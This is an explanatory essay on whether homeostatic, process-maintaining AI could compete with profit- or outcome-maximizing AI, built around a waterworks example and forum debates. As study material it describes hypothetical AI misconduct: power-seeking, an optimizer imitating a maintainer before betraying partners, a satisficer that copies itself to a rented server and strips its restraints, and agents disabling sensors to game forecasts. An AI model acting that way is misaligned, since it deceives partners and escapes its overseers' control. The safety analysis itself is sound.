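# Can AI that maintains processes compete with AI that optimizes outcomes?

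## What a process-maintaining system is, and what being outcompeted would mean

A process-maintaining system acts to keep a process, or a set of measured variables, within acceptable bounds, and stops acting once it is within them. The usual examples are a thermostat and a living body, which sweats, shivers and gets thirsty to keep its temperature and water content at levels it can survive. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, propose building advanced AI this way instead of building the more familiar kind of agent, which ranks its possible actions by their results and takes the highest-ranked one, however good things already are. The concern is that a very capable agent of the familiar kind would keep pursuing its one result at the expense of everything its designers forgot to mention.

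An obvious doubt about the proposal concerns competition more than engineering. If one company or state runs a system that stops at a sufficient result, and a rival runs one that always pursues more, the rival may take the market or the territory, and the first system's good behaviour will then matter little. Almost nobody has tested this directly. The evidence comes mostly from neighbouring fields such as control engineering, economics and computer security, and how far it applies depends on what counts as a maintaining system and what counts as losing.

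### A waterworks run two ways

Suppose a city hands its waterworks to an AI system. The council requires it to keep pressure in the mains near 4 bar and chlorine near 0.5 milligrams per litre. The system starts pumps, opens valves and doses chemicals whenever a reading drifts, and does nothing when every reading is good. This is a *process maintainer*, or maintainer for short. The value or range it tries to hold is its *set point*, and anything that pushes a reading away from the set point, such as a burst pipe or a saboteur, is a *disturbance*.

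Suppose the water company's owners instead install a system that maximizes profit. On most days it also keeps the pressure up, because customers with dry taps do not pay. It mends a leak only when the lost water costs more than the repair. The two systems differ most when nothing needs fixing, because the maintainer then idles while the profit system tries out another tariff or looks for a neighbouring utility to buy. The profit system is an *outcome optimizer*, or optimizer, which chooses actions by how much they improve some result, without treating any level of it as enough. Money and influence help with almost any result, so an optimizer has an ongoing reason to gather them. The AI safety literature calls this tendency *power-seeking*.

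### Two formulas for "enough"

In reinforcement learning a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, so anyone who wants to train a maintainer this way has to write "enough" as a formula. Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, propose a simple one:

R = −Σᵢ wᵢ · (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

The reward is minus the weighted sum of each variable i's squared distance from its target, where the weight w reflects how much that variable matters. In the waterworks, pressure might have weight 1 and chlorine weight 100, because chlorine readings are small numbers and would otherwise barely affect the total. With pressure at 3 bar and chlorine at 0.6, the reward is −[1 × (4 − 3)² + 100 × (0.5 − 0.6)²], which is −2. Raising the pressure to 4 bar improves the reward to −1, but raising it to 5 bar brings the reward back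 to −2, because a surplus bar is exactly as bad as a missing one. When both readings are on target, the reward is 0 and no action can raise it further, whereas profit has no such maximum.

The squaring also steers effort towards whatever is furthest from its target. Raising the pressure from 3 to 3.5 bar gains 0.75, and the next half bar gains only 0.25. With a target, more eventually becomes worse, and Pihlakas and Three Laws distinguish this from plain diminishing returns, where each extra unit is worth less than the last but more is still better. They reserve diminishing returns for aims that have no natural target, such as accumulating money, so an agent built to their plan would not be a pure maintainer.

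A second formula rewards improvement instead of position. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, take it from earlier work on how animals learn to meet bodily needs:

r_{t+1} = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

Here D is the *drive*, a measure of how far the agent's internal state is from its set point, and β is a constant that sets the scale. The agent earns reward for whatever reduces the drive between one moment and the next. In one of their simulated worlds the agent has an energy level s with a set point of 0, the drive is s², and β is 100. Every time step uses up 0.003 units of energy and a meal adds 0.1. For an agent that starts hungry, at −0.2, those constants give the following rewards:

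| Energy before | Action | Energy after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.200 | eat | −0.103 | +2.94 |
| −0.103 | eat | −0.006 | +1.06 |
| −0.006 | eat | +0.091 | −0.82 |
| −0.006 | wait | −0.009 | −0.0045 |

The third meal does harm, and waiting costs next to nothing.

Such an agent gains nothing by starving itself to earn reward for eating. A reinforcement learner maximizes a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1. The discounted drive-reduction rewards add up to β[D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)]. The starting drive D₀ is fixed, so the agent does best by keeping the discounted total of its future drives small. It therefore has a reason to prevent deviations as well as correct them.

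The two formulas also differ in which variables they cover. Yoshida and Man's set points belong to the agent's own body, and the simulation ends if its energy strays too far. Pihlakas and Three Laws allow targets in the outside world, including a target of zero people harmed. The waterworks system also has outside targets. It maintains the city's water, and its reward protects the system itself only so far as the water depends on it, which could be a handicap in a competition for survival.

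Neither formula guarantees that a system will be a maintainer. Yoshida and Man trained their agents with a standard algorithm that maximizes total reward, though that total has a ceiling. If a system with such a reward spent every idle hour fortifying the pumping station to make a shortfall ever less likely, it would be an optimizer by the definition above, because it would not stop when the process needed nothing more.

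### From the thermostat to the agent with many drives

The simplest maintainer follows a fixed rule, such as opening a reservoir's inlet when the level falls below 70 per cent and closing it at 90. It needs little computation and is easy to check, but it responds slowly because it doesn't forecast and acts only after the level has changed.

A regulator that predicts disturbances contains some model of what is coming. If a reservoir's regulator forecasts a heatwave, it fills the reservoir two days early, and the water level may never leave its range. The regulator is still a maintainer if it stops once both the current and forecast levels are within range, even though acting before anything is wrong resembles ambitious planning.

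Another type, the *homeostatic agent*, has several drives, each of which switches on when its variable leaves its range and off when the variable returns. The name comes from homeostasis, the body's regulation of its internal state. The hard part is choosing between drives. Pihlakas and Three Laws point out that an agent that tried to keep food and drink perfectly balanced at every moment would spend its time running between the two and collect too little of either. It therefore has to neglect one need for a while and judge for how long. Unless the agent can give up on a target it cannot reach, that target will always be the furthest from satisfied and take up all its effort. In the waterworks, such a target might be full pressure in a hillside district, which no amount of pumping can achieve until someone digs up the street. The operators may also change the targets, and the agent should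 neither resist the change nor try to bring one about.

The question of competition is mainly about this last grade, and to some extent the second. Thermostats and pressure valves are very common, and nobody expects optimizers to replace them. But they survive as parts of larger systems that people run for other purposes, so their success is weak evidence about how a homeostatic agent would fare if it had to run a firm, or defend a network, against an optimizer of similar ability.

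Maintaining a process is different from *process supervision*, a way of training language models in which a grader rewards the individual steps of a model's reasoning and not just the final answer. Process supervision concerns what earns reward during training, while maintaining a process concerns what a system does once it is running. A model trained with process supervision could run the waterworks for maximum profit, reasoning soundly at every step, and a maintainer could be trained only on an outcome, such as how far the pressure strayed over a month.

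### Whether a maintainer has goals

Maintainers are arguably goal-directed, although alternatives to the optimizer are often discussed as AI "without goal-directed behaviour". Richard Kennaway, commenting on Sourbut's *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour* (2022), counts an entity as goal-directed if it observes the world and varies its actions as necessary to steer the world somewhere. Even the reservoir's fixed rule meets this weak definition.

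Requiring a goal-directed system to maximize expected utility would exclude nothing, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Expected utility is a numerical score for how good each outcome is, averaged over the chances of each. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from AI Impacts, recounts the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground, which maximizes a utility function that awards a point for each twitch it makes. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had already set the definition aside in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* because it fails to pick out the behaviour that people are worried about.

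*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. A system's score reflects how much better one can predict its choices by assuming that it is optimizing a given utility function than by guessing at random. For example, if a mouse has cheese to its left or right, it scores 0.69 if it always goes towards the cheese (the natural logarithm of 2, the most that a choice between two options allows), 0.19 if it does so 80 per cent of the time, and 0 if it moves at random. A valve controller that always makes the right correction would also score 0.69 for holding the reservoir level. A good maintainer is therefore at the top of the scale with a good optimizer, and the two differ in the utility function each one serves.

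Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any such measure can be objective, because the answer depends on how the analyst describes the goal and the surroundings. They imagine a mouse for which left and right lead to the same end, so that purposeful and random movement look alike. The same can happen with a process-maintaining system. When the reservoir is full enough that either valve setting would keep it so, the system's choices give no evidence of a goal, though the same system will look strongly goal-directed an hour into a drought. The *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* had already argued that nobody can decide whether to pursue less goal-directed designs until someone can define them. Testing whether a system stops when it has enough avoids some of this trouble, but an observer still has to know which variables to watch.

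### Where the idea comes from

The ideas behind process-maintaining systems are old. Yoshida and Man trace theirs to the physiologist Walter Cannon, who wrote about homeostasis in the 1930s, and to Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback). They based their model of an agent on Ashby's self-correcting "homeostat". Within AI safety, Roland Pihlakas was writing about goal structures based on homeostasis in 2017, and in 2018 he proposed a project on whether people could more easily interrupt and correct agents with such goals.

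Shah made the broader case against assuming that advanced AI will be an optimizer in a series of posts published in 2018 and 2019. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) argued that superintelligence does not require a system to pursue a goal, and listed other models, including a collection of narrow services that each work on a short, bounded task. The list did not include homeostatic agents. Shah also granted that economic efficiency would probably make advanced AI goal-directed by default. Wei Dai replied in a comment that an alternative design has to be both safe and efficient, and that competitive pressure may turn it back into something close to a goal-directed agent.

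Pihlakas went on to co-author posts on agents with many objectives in 2021 and 2022, followed by a set of test environments and, in January 2025, the post that contains the formula above. His later work with Sruthi Kuriakose tests whether language models can hold a set point over long runs. In March 2025, contributors to LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this literature appears, addressed competition directly, debating whether homeostatic agents could compete with single-minded maximizers.

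### Three ways to lose

The choice of measure would decide any comparison of performance between a maintainer and an optimizer. Running the same waterworks, a perfect profit maximizer would earn at least as much as any other system, and a perfect maintainer would hold the water pressure at least as steady. A waterworks that earns less than it could but delivers clean water year after year still provides what the council asked for. It has been outcompeted when it is no longer there to do the job, when it has become too small a part of the world to matter, or when it can no longer hold its set point.

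A process-maintaining system could be outcompeted by never being built. The performance, money or time that a developer gives up to use a safer design is its *safety tax*, and buyers who find the tax too high will install a profit-optimizing system from the start. Pihlakas and Three Laws accept this for the extreme case, writing that an AI that put all its resources into verifying its own safety would be "a losing strategy" because nobody would build it or give it resources.

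Rivals can also outgrow a process-maintaining system without any hostile act. The profit-maximizing company reinvests, buys the utilities in the next three towns and hires away the engineers. *Selection* is the process by which some kinds of agent or firm become a larger share of a population because they survive, grow or are copied more. It can reduce maintainers to a very small share of the industry even while each of them works exactly as designed.

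A process-maintaining system can also be outcompeted when an adversary defeats it. Any defender has a *safe region*, the set of conditions it must never leave, and within that a *winning region*, from which it can stay safe whatever the attacker does. A waterworks with a full reservoir and two working pumps may be in the winning region. If one pump is out of order, the taps still run normally and every reading is within bounds, but the waterworks has left the winning region because a single act of sabotage could now cut off the water.

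A city could protect its maintainer from one of these threats and leave it open to another. A legal monopoly stops rivals from outgrowing the waterworks but doesn't keep intruders out of its control system. Even if no intruder could break into that system, it might still lose the contract to a cheaper bidder.

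## Arguments that optimizers win, and the replies

The oldest argument for expecting optimizers to win is that they do more for the people who pay for them. It would be supported if a cheaper bidder took the waterworks contract. Other arguments are that agents which gather influence will come to outnumber the rest, and that an enemy can easily exploit a system that only holds things steady. The main reply is that maintainers are safer to make deals with. People have mostly made these arguments in essays and forum comments, without experiments, so the arguments are more useful for identifying what would have to be true for either side to win than for predicting which side would.

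### Economic efficiency

Rohin Shah set out the efficiency argument in 2019. With the step about competition made explicit, it runs:

1. People have goals, and they build AI to help reach them.
2. A system that searches for the best route to a goal can find methods that no person had thought of.
3. Buyers choose the systems that serve their goals best.
4. So people will mostly build and buy AI that pursues goals.

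Shah's example of an unforeseen method is move 37 in a game played by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Shah thought this part of the argument was good because goal-directed search was one of the few known ways for an AI system to do better than people.

Shah replies that when a person and an AI system work together, only the pair has to be directed at the person's goal. For example, a person might decide each day what the system should do, and the system might plan only that day's work. At the waterworks, the directors could go on pursuing profit and give the system its pressure targets each morning. Shah acknowledges that this reply is weaker when the system is much more capable than the person, because the person then probably does best to hand over most decisions, which makes the system look goal-directed. Shah also does not claim that the daily arrangement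 is safe, since a very powerful optimizer could do great harm in a day.

Another reply is that searching for new methods doesn't require an unlimited goal. A Go program searches for winning moves, but once it has won, it can't win any more. A waterworks maintainer could likewise search thousands of pumping schedules for one that restores 4 bar after a burst main, and stop when it finds one. The efficiency argument therefore applies most strongly to jobs where the buyer always wants more, such as trading shares. A maintainer can provide steady water pressure, but the buyer also wants it cheaply, and a system with targets only for pressure and chlorine has no reason to look for savings.

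Wei Dai replied to *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that optimizers provide economic efficiency "for free", whereas competition may push an alternative back towards an optimizer. This could happen at the waterworks without anyone choosing it. The directors might set targets daily in the first year, then monthly to save on salaries, and eventually ask the system to propose its own targets that take the company's finances into account.

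Shah answered that a chance of catastrophe is itself an economic cost, so the alternative can earn less and still compete. Suppose the profit system earns 12 million a year, the maintainer earns 10 million, and the profit system might cause a disaster costing 100 million. The maintainer is the better choice if the yearly chance of disaster is above 2 per cent. But if the company would pay only 20 million of the damage and the residents would bear the rest, the company does better with the profit system until the chance passes 10 per cent. Shah's answer is therefore weakest where the damage falls on outsiders. Shah added that people might also build the riskier system because they underestimate the danger or are racing a competitor, and agreed that Dai's point was a serious one. Dai considered the two approaches about equally unpromising as routes to safe AI.

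### Selection for influence

Optimizers could also spread without any buyer wanting one. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolutionary pressure will shape AI systems whatever their makers intend:

1. AI systems will vary, because many firms and states will adapt them to different tasks under different restrictions.
2. Successful designs will persist, because other developers will copy them.
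3. Systems that seek power and accept weaker restrictions will succeed more often.
4. So those systems will become the most common and the most influential.

Hendrycks argues that restrictions put an AI system at a disadvantage because they leave it fewer options. A system ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught. The less restricted system may seldom break the law, but it does better whenever a crime would be useful and unlikely to be detected. Hendrycks adds that AI could evolve quickly, because AI systems can copy and modify themselves within minutes and millions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. The paper presents all this through a story that it labels speculative. It also describes a world where one trustworthy laboratory supplies nearly everyone's AI, so the laboratory's intentions determine what AI is like, but Hendrycks considers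 that world highly improbable.

Hendrycks compares strongly and weakly restricted agents, not maintainers and optimizers. The argument still applies if a system can lose influence by stopping at "enough", and a simple calculation suggests that it can. Suppose maintainers run a hundred waterworks and never expand, while an optimizer starts with one and doubles its number every year. After seven years the optimizer runs 128, and after ten it runs 1,024, or 91 per cent of the total, although no maintainer has failed. This result requires room to expand. If the country needs only 101 waterworks, the optimizer can grow only by taking over the others, and a maintainer whose owners refuse to sell keeps its share.

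In 2021, Katja Grace of AI Impacts described a related pressure towards coherence, which means having preferences that fit together well enough that the agent doesn't waste its own resources. In her example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for the morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. The program might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or it might lose out to less wasteful rivals. Grace expects all three pressures to make agents more goal-directed on average, since an agent that works partly against itself has less effect on the world. But she says nobody knows how strong the pressures are, and points out that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

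The coherence argument threatens maintainers less than it first appears to. A reward with fixed weights on pressure and chlorine is already consistent, and it still has a maximum. Grace also expects an agent that makes its preferences consistent to stay mostly the same, with fewer conflicts. On this view, a homeostatic agent that wasted effort switching between drives would learn to trade them off consistently and keep its set points. Whether it would then guard those set points without limit, as an optimizer would, is a separate dispute.

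In the LessWrong debate of March 2025, the participant who defended homeostatic agents replied directly to the selection argument. They agreed that the best survivors will be agents that try to survive, but argued that selection should work against an agent that also tries to make as many paperclips as possible, because it has to use resources on paperclips that an agent maintaining only the conditions of its own survival does not.

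This reply defends an AI that maintains itself, rather than one that maintains something for other people. A new pump for the hillside district is as unnecessary to the waterworks system's own survival as a paperclip, except that the city pays for the pump. An agent with no such extras would maintain only itself, and few people would have a reason to buy one.

The reply also doesn't cover agents that grow but have no extras. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the values of such agents "locust-like", meaning that they favour growth and power for their own sake. Carlsmith worries that these values could outcompete good ones even if people solved the technical problem of aligning AI. One possible answer is the *strategy-stealing assumption* that agents with other values can copy whatever the most competitive agents do and so keep their share of influence. For example, a maintainer might expand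 for now and return to its set points later.

Carlsmith considers the possible failure of this assumption a deeper threat than conflicts that leave everyone poorer. It could fail because staying the same while growing takes effort. An agent that means to return to its set points has to check that every copy and successor still has them, while an agent content with any powerful successor can skip the check. But a paperclip maximizer has to check its successors too, so if the effort is large, selection would work against single-minded optimizers as well as maintainers, and favor agents that spread without much concern for what their descendants value.

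### Exploiting what a maintainer holds steady

An opponent in the 2025 debate objected that maintainers are easy to exploit because they react in known ways to known readings, and in a conflict someone else can change the readings or the things being measured. The opponent concluded that a maintainer works well as a tool in surroundings its owner controls, but would fail at keeping order or winning a war.

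At the waterworks, a saboteur could alter the chlorine sensor so that it reads 0.3 milligrams per litre too low. When the water contains the correct 0.5, the sensor shows 0.2, so the system adds chlorine until the sensor shows 0.5 and the water contains 0.8. A saboteur could also open hydrants across the city without touching the sensors. The pressure actually falls, the system correctly runs its pumps in response, and the reservoir drains.

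The defender of homeostatic agents replied that optimizers have the same weakness, because an enemy can exploit any gap between an agent's model and the world. Someone who fed the profit system a false forecast of heavy rain could get it to sell its reserves just before a drought. The defender conceded that a single feedback loop pushing the wrong way can destroy a homeostatic agent, but thought a wrong model was just as fatal to an optimizer.

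Many protections work equally well for both designs. If either system uses the middle reading from three chlorine sensors, a saboteur has to corrupt two of them. The designs differ more in when they start looking for saboteurs. The profit system has a reason to look whenever the expected savings exceed the cost, even if every reading is normal. A maintainer has a reason only if its designers made sensor reliability one of the variables it maintains, or if it forecasts attacks the way it forecasts heatwaves. The objection is therefore strong against a thermostat but weaker against a maintainer like this, provided its designers thought of the right variables.

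An enemy can also attack a homeostatic agent without touching its sensors, by deceiving or bribing the operators who can change its targets. Dai argued in 2019 that most alternatives to goal-directed AI have a similar weakness, because they keep a person in the loop and that person can be manipulated. An optimizer with a fixed goal avoids this weakness by not accepting correction, but most people who propose maintainers want AI to remain correctable.

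The opponent replied to the claim of equal weakness by arguing that whatever makes a maintainer predictable also makes it exploitable. A partner can foresee what a maintainer will do because its drives are few and known, and an enemy can use the same knowledge to list its weak points. A maintainer can avoid part of this problem, because the partner mainly needs to know what will make it act, while many attackers also need to know how it will act. The waterworks could publish that it will step in when pressure falls below 3 bar, but choose at random which reserve pump to start. This would not help against the saboteur with the hydrants, who only needs the pumps to run.

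The same opponent admitted that conflict makes optimizers hard to control. Suppose a political group sends bots to befriend someone's friends and spread propaganda. The person responds by using an AI system to check the bots' claims, trace who sent them and warn the friends. If the system goes too far, the person ends up as suspicious of outsiders as a cult member. A government's version might get rid of every adversary and leave a totalitarian society. An optimizer could therefore win the conflict but ruin what its owners wanted it to defend.

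### Maintainers as trading partners

Predictability is also the basis of the main argument in favour of maintainers, which opened the 2025 debate:

1. Agents do better when others are willing to trade and ally with them.
2. Others prefer partners whose reasons for breaking an agreement they can foresee.
3. A maintainer's reasons are local and temporary, while an optimizer's depend on its plans for the whole future.
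4. So maintainers will have a competitive advantage wherever cooperation pays.

A thirsty agent may turn on whoever stands between it and water, but anyone can see when that might happen. A paperclip maximizer might cooperate for decades and then turn on its partner because it expects doing so to yield 0.01 per cent more paperclips in the end. Anyone doing business with an agent that maximized the number of sand crabs in North America would need to know a good deal about sand crabs to tell when the agent's interests might conflict with their own.

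Some people think optimizers are the more predictable kind of AI. Shah discussed this view using the example of a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, in which one can predict that Carlsen will win but not which moves he will make. Predicting the outcome does little to help a trading partner, who needs to know whether the optimizer's next move will be at the partner's expense.

A standard calculation from the theory of repeated games estimates when an optimizer would break a contract. Suppose a city buys extra water from a neighbouring utility, the contract earns the utility 1 million a year, and the utility values each year's income at 95 per cent of the previous year's. The future of the contract is then worth 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 19 million to the utility. If the utility maximizes profit, it keeps the contract until a breach would gain it more than 19 million at once. If it runs on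 a maintainer, it breaks the contract when its own reservoir runs low, and the city can check the reservoir. The maintainer's advantage is largest when nobody can estimate what a breach would be worth to the optimizer. With a plain profit maximizer, the city can estimate this fairly well and write a penalty into the contract that makes a breach unprofitable.

Opponents replied that an optimizer could imitate a maintainer. The defender thought this would be hard work, because the imitator would have to invent a plausible set of drives and keep deciding whether to break character. But one opponent pointed out that if there are real maintainers to copy, the imitator can copy them until a rare opportunity arises, and only then has to decide. A good record is then weak evidence that a partner is a real maintainer. Suppose a city thinks its partner is equally likely to be a maintainer or an imitator,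 and an imitator has a 2 per cent chance each year of getting an opportunity worth taking. An imitator would go ten years without a breach 82 per cent of the time, so after ten good years the city should be only 55 per cent confident that its partner is a real maintainer.

However, imitation has a drawback that participants in the debate overlooked. To convince its partners, an optimizer imitating a maintainer must either stop when it has enough, and so give up the growth that was supposed to make optimizers win, or hide its growth from them. The more closely partners watch for expansion, the more the imitator has to behave like a maintainer.

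Opponents also argued that a group of optimizers with reliable ways to enforce agreements with one another would do better than a group of maintainers. The defender asked whether this would work between agents that understand different things, such as one that maximizes Apple's share price and one that maximizes sand crabs. Any agreement between them has to list what each must not do, and the sand crab maximizer is better placed to notice which harmful acts the list has missed. Such agreements are therefore likely to work best when they cover a few things that both sides can measure.

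A more basic problem is that AI systems may never choose their own partners. One opponent expected people to use homeostatic AI to answer requests, as they use language models, rather than let it trade independently. The city would then deal with the water company rather than with the AI running its pumps. The company's directors pursue profit whichever system they use, so a trustworthy pump controller would do little for the company's reputation.

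The defender took examples from everyday life. A government's leaders try to win half the votes, not all of them, and a landlord wants rent to pay for ordinary needs. Both behave like maintainers, and people deal with both all the time. The defender granted that some corporations behave more like optimizers, because gaining resources doesn't reduce their drive for more. An opponent then asked whether such corporations have more money and power than the rest. That is a fair test, because maintainers could end up with a small share of the economy even if everyone preferred to deal with them.

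### Defending by moving first

Maintainers might not need to match a strong optimizer if they could stop one from becoming strong. In 2018, a commenter on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* guessed that agents "not primarily goal-directed" can be good at defending against goal-directed ones, especially if they move first and keep the others from gaining power. The commenter meant systems that follow the directions of a sane operator and can tell that operator from an attacker.

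The opposing view, from another comment in the same discussion, is that some people will be tempted to build agents that are better than humans at achieving goals, and that the most obvious way for everyone else to compete or defend themselves is to build their own. Shah agreed with the argument but thought it left room for solutions other than working out how to align an optimizer.

Moving first requires an unusual set point, such as "no other system controls more than 1 per cent of the world's computing power". A city's waterworks can keep unfamiliar software off its own network, but it can't enforce a worldwide limit like that. Only a state or an alliance could try, and it would have to act quickly. If a hostile system doubles its share every month and can't be stopped once it reaches 10 per cent, the defenders have a little over three months to stop it after it passes 1 per cent.

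The claim also depends on how many resources defence takes compared with attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines whether aligned defensive AI could hold off hostile AI capable of taking over, and treats the answer as depending on which side has the advantage in key domains. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, a maintainer could defend itself without ever expanding. If attack takes fewer, a head start only delays the problem, unless the maintainer uses the time to prevent rivals from gaining the ability to attack.

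### Which disputes evidence could settle

Part of the disagreement is about words. A commenter on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* asked Shah in what sense "do what this other agent likes" is not a goal. Shah later agreed to stop calling such systems "not goal-directed", and kept only the distinction between pursuing one's own goals and pursuing someone else's. No experiment could decide which label is right, and if Rajcic and Søgaard are correct, no objective measure could either. Researchers can still study whether such a system competes, because they can record its resources and market share whatever it is called.

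The other disputes are empirical, at least in principle:

| Dispute | Possible test | Result that would favour optimizers |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Give both designs the same job, underlying model and computing power | The optimizer delivers equally steady service for less money, or operators keep loosening the maintainer's limits |
| Selection | Let both designs earn resources over many rounds, and copy the successful ones | The maintainers' share keeps falling after the room for growth has run out |
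| Exploitability | Give attackers equal budgets against both designs | The same budget does more damage to the process the maintainer runs |
| Partnership | Let agents choose partners from a group that includes imitators | Imitators get agreements as good as those of real maintainers |
| Moving first | Give maintainers head starts of different lengths | No head start that they can afford is long enough |

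Researchers could run the tests of efficiency and exploitability with existing AI agents. The test of partnership is harder, because an imitator that waits for a rare opportunity may behave perfectly throughout the experiment. The test of selection is the hardest to interpret, because the experimenter must decide how much room there is to grow and whether takeovers are possible. Judging by the waterworks example, those choices could determine the winner.

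## Whether a capable maintainer turns into an optimizer

Whether maintainers can compete with optimizers is only worth studying if a capable maintainer remains a maintainer. In the LessWrong debate of March 2025, an opponent of homeostatic agents argued that it could not. If an agent responds to an imbalance by also trying to make future imbalance less likely, the opponent argued, it is in effect an unlimited optimizer. If it only corrects the current deviation, it is weak, because a powerful agent is one that can steer distant places and times towards a target. A maintainer would then be either as dangerous as an optimizer or unable to compete with one.

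### One hundred paperclips in a bin

Suppose that an AI system's only job is to keep 100 paperclips in a bin, and that an open bin has a 20 per cent chance of losing a clip in the coming year. A lid cuts the chance to 5 per cent, a lock to 0.8 per cent, a night guard to 0.1 per cent and a concrete vault to 0.01 per cent.

A system told to keep the chance of loss in the coming year below 1 per cent fits the lock and stops. If it is told instead to make that chance as small as possible, it goes on to the guard, the vault and further protections, because no measure brings the chance to exactly zero. Both rules require forecasting and lead the system to act before any clip is missing, but only the second gives it a use for unlimited resources.

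The defender of homeostatic agents made much the same reply, expecting such an agent to act when its forecast leaves the acceptable bounds and stop when the forecast returns to them. The defender asked what pressure would turn this behavior into a drive to minimize risk that outranks all the agent's other drives. The opponent answered that an optimizer doesn't need a single simple aim. A person who puts everything into becoming a billionaire or winning a war may have complicated motives and still ruins whatever those motives leave out. That is true, but a complicated aim can also have a stopping point.

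The exact wording of the rule determines whether the system can stop improving its defences. The lock leaves a yearly risk of 0.8 per cent, which compounds to a 55 per cent chance of losing a clip within a century. That would be too high if the designers had written "keep the chance of *ever* losing a clip below 1 per cent". To meet that rule for even a thousand years, the system would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.001 per cent, a tenth of the risk with the vault. With no time limit, it would have to keep improving its defences forever. A maintainer therefore needs a limit on how far ahead it plans as well as an acceptable level of risk.

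Even with a well-worded rule, a maintainer has no stopping point while its target is out of reach. If thieves learn to defeat every new lock, the risk stays above 1 per cent and the maintainer works as hard as an optimizer would. A rival that keeps growing could have the same effect. The two designs differ again only when the thieves give up and the maintainer stops building.

An agent that acts on forecasts might also change the forecast instead of the situation. The paperclip system could lower its predicted losses by unplugging the camera that shows thieves approaching. The defender expected training to remove this habit quickly, because the clips would still disappear. A participant in the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) described a version that training might not catch. If a system must never let its expected success fall below some level,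 it can reach that level and then switch itself off so that no new information can lower its estimate. As with saboteurs, the remedy is for the system to maintain its own sensors, and here its forecaster too.

### Handing the work to an optimizer

A maintainer could keep its own behaviour within bounds and still create an optimizer to do its work. Armstrong made the argument about *satisficers*, agents that are content once their expected result reaches a set level. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips is content when it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. Let U be the result it cares about and E the expected value. Then, Armstrong argued, in general:

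E(U, if an agent that maximizes U exists) ≥ E(U, if an agent that satisfices U exists)

Whenever a satisficer and a maximizer decide differently, the satisficer has chosen an option with a lower expected result. A satisficer with a complicated job can therefore reach its target by rewriting itself as a maximizer and then doing the job that way, which may be easier than doing it as a satisficer.

A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. As a maximizer, she would hold out for 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets her target. She falls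 short as a satisficer because she accepts the first offer that is good enough. If she could commit to a whole plan in advance, she could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting anything.

When staying a satisficer would also meet the target, Armstrong's inequality gives the agent no reason to prefer either course. Its choice then depends on how its designers told it to break ties. This is a weakness in the definition of a satisficer, and a maintainer can avoid it by following a rule to choose the smallest sufficient action. Under that rule, the paperclip system installs a lock rather than a vault when either would be enough.

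A target with an upper limit also gives some protection. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that only values having between 8 and 11 paperclips would rather stay as it is than become one that makes as many as it can. Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximizer with a limited utility function, and the two agreed that the rest of their disagreement was about words. The upper limit gives the agent a practical reason not to build a machine that makes too many paperclips, but no reason to avoid building one that maximizes the chance of having the right number.

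A commenter on the 2025 post by Pihlakas and Three Laws imagined an AI whose sole aim is to keep 100 paperclips in a bin. The AI is "lazy", because every thought and action carries a small penalty, so it doesn't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in safety. But it can rent a server, copy its own code there and delete the part that makes the copy lazy. The copy then works without rest to raise the chance of success from 99.99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent, and the original gets a small benefit for almost no effort. The commenter thinks giving the original more objectives doesn't help, because it can attend to the others while the copy builds the fortress.

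Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, and described homeostasis as necessary but not sufficient for a safe agent. But he or she disputed that making the copy has no downside for the agent, because whoever launches a helper is responsible for what it does. In Pihlakas's view, the helper should also respect the main agent's other targets, which a fortress might harm, and should stop building when the same resources would do more good elsewhere. Pihlakas added that someone who orders 100 paperclips probably means to take them away, so there may be no reason to guard the bin forever.

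Several of these answers assume a well-designed helper, but the objection is that the helper may not be well designed. The lazy AI, for example, deletes the code that would have kept its copy moderate. Responsibility is a better answer because it penalizes the original agent for damage its helpers do, provided that its designers count that damage as the agent's own and the agent can foresee it.

The 1 per cent rule also weakens the objection. The lazy AI makes the copy because it values any increase in safety, however small, and only the effort holds it back. A maintainer whose bin already has a 0.8 per cent risk gains nothing from the copy. But if the lock breaks and the risk rises to 5 per cent, launching a tireless copy is one way to bring it back down. The maintainer is therefore most likely to create an optimizer in an emergency, when people also have the least time to check. Its designers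 could add a target of zero helpers still running after the emergency, but they would have to define "helper" broadly enough to include a contractor, a script or a rewritten version of the maintainer itself. Armstrong thought only very well-programmed restrictions could rule out every variant.

Other designs address the cause of the problem. Armstrong's 2017 *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* describes a "doubly-bounded" satisficer that doesn't turn into a maximizer, at least not directly. Armstrong admitted that the design isn't directly useful, so it shows only that such agents are possible. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* introduces algorithms that make the expected value of some variable equal to a target instead of as large as possible. Such an agent has no reason to overshoot on average. But individual outcomes can still miss the target, since an even chance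 of 80 or 120 paperclips has an expected value of 100. An agent like this running a waterworks would also need limits on how far the pressure may stray on any one day.

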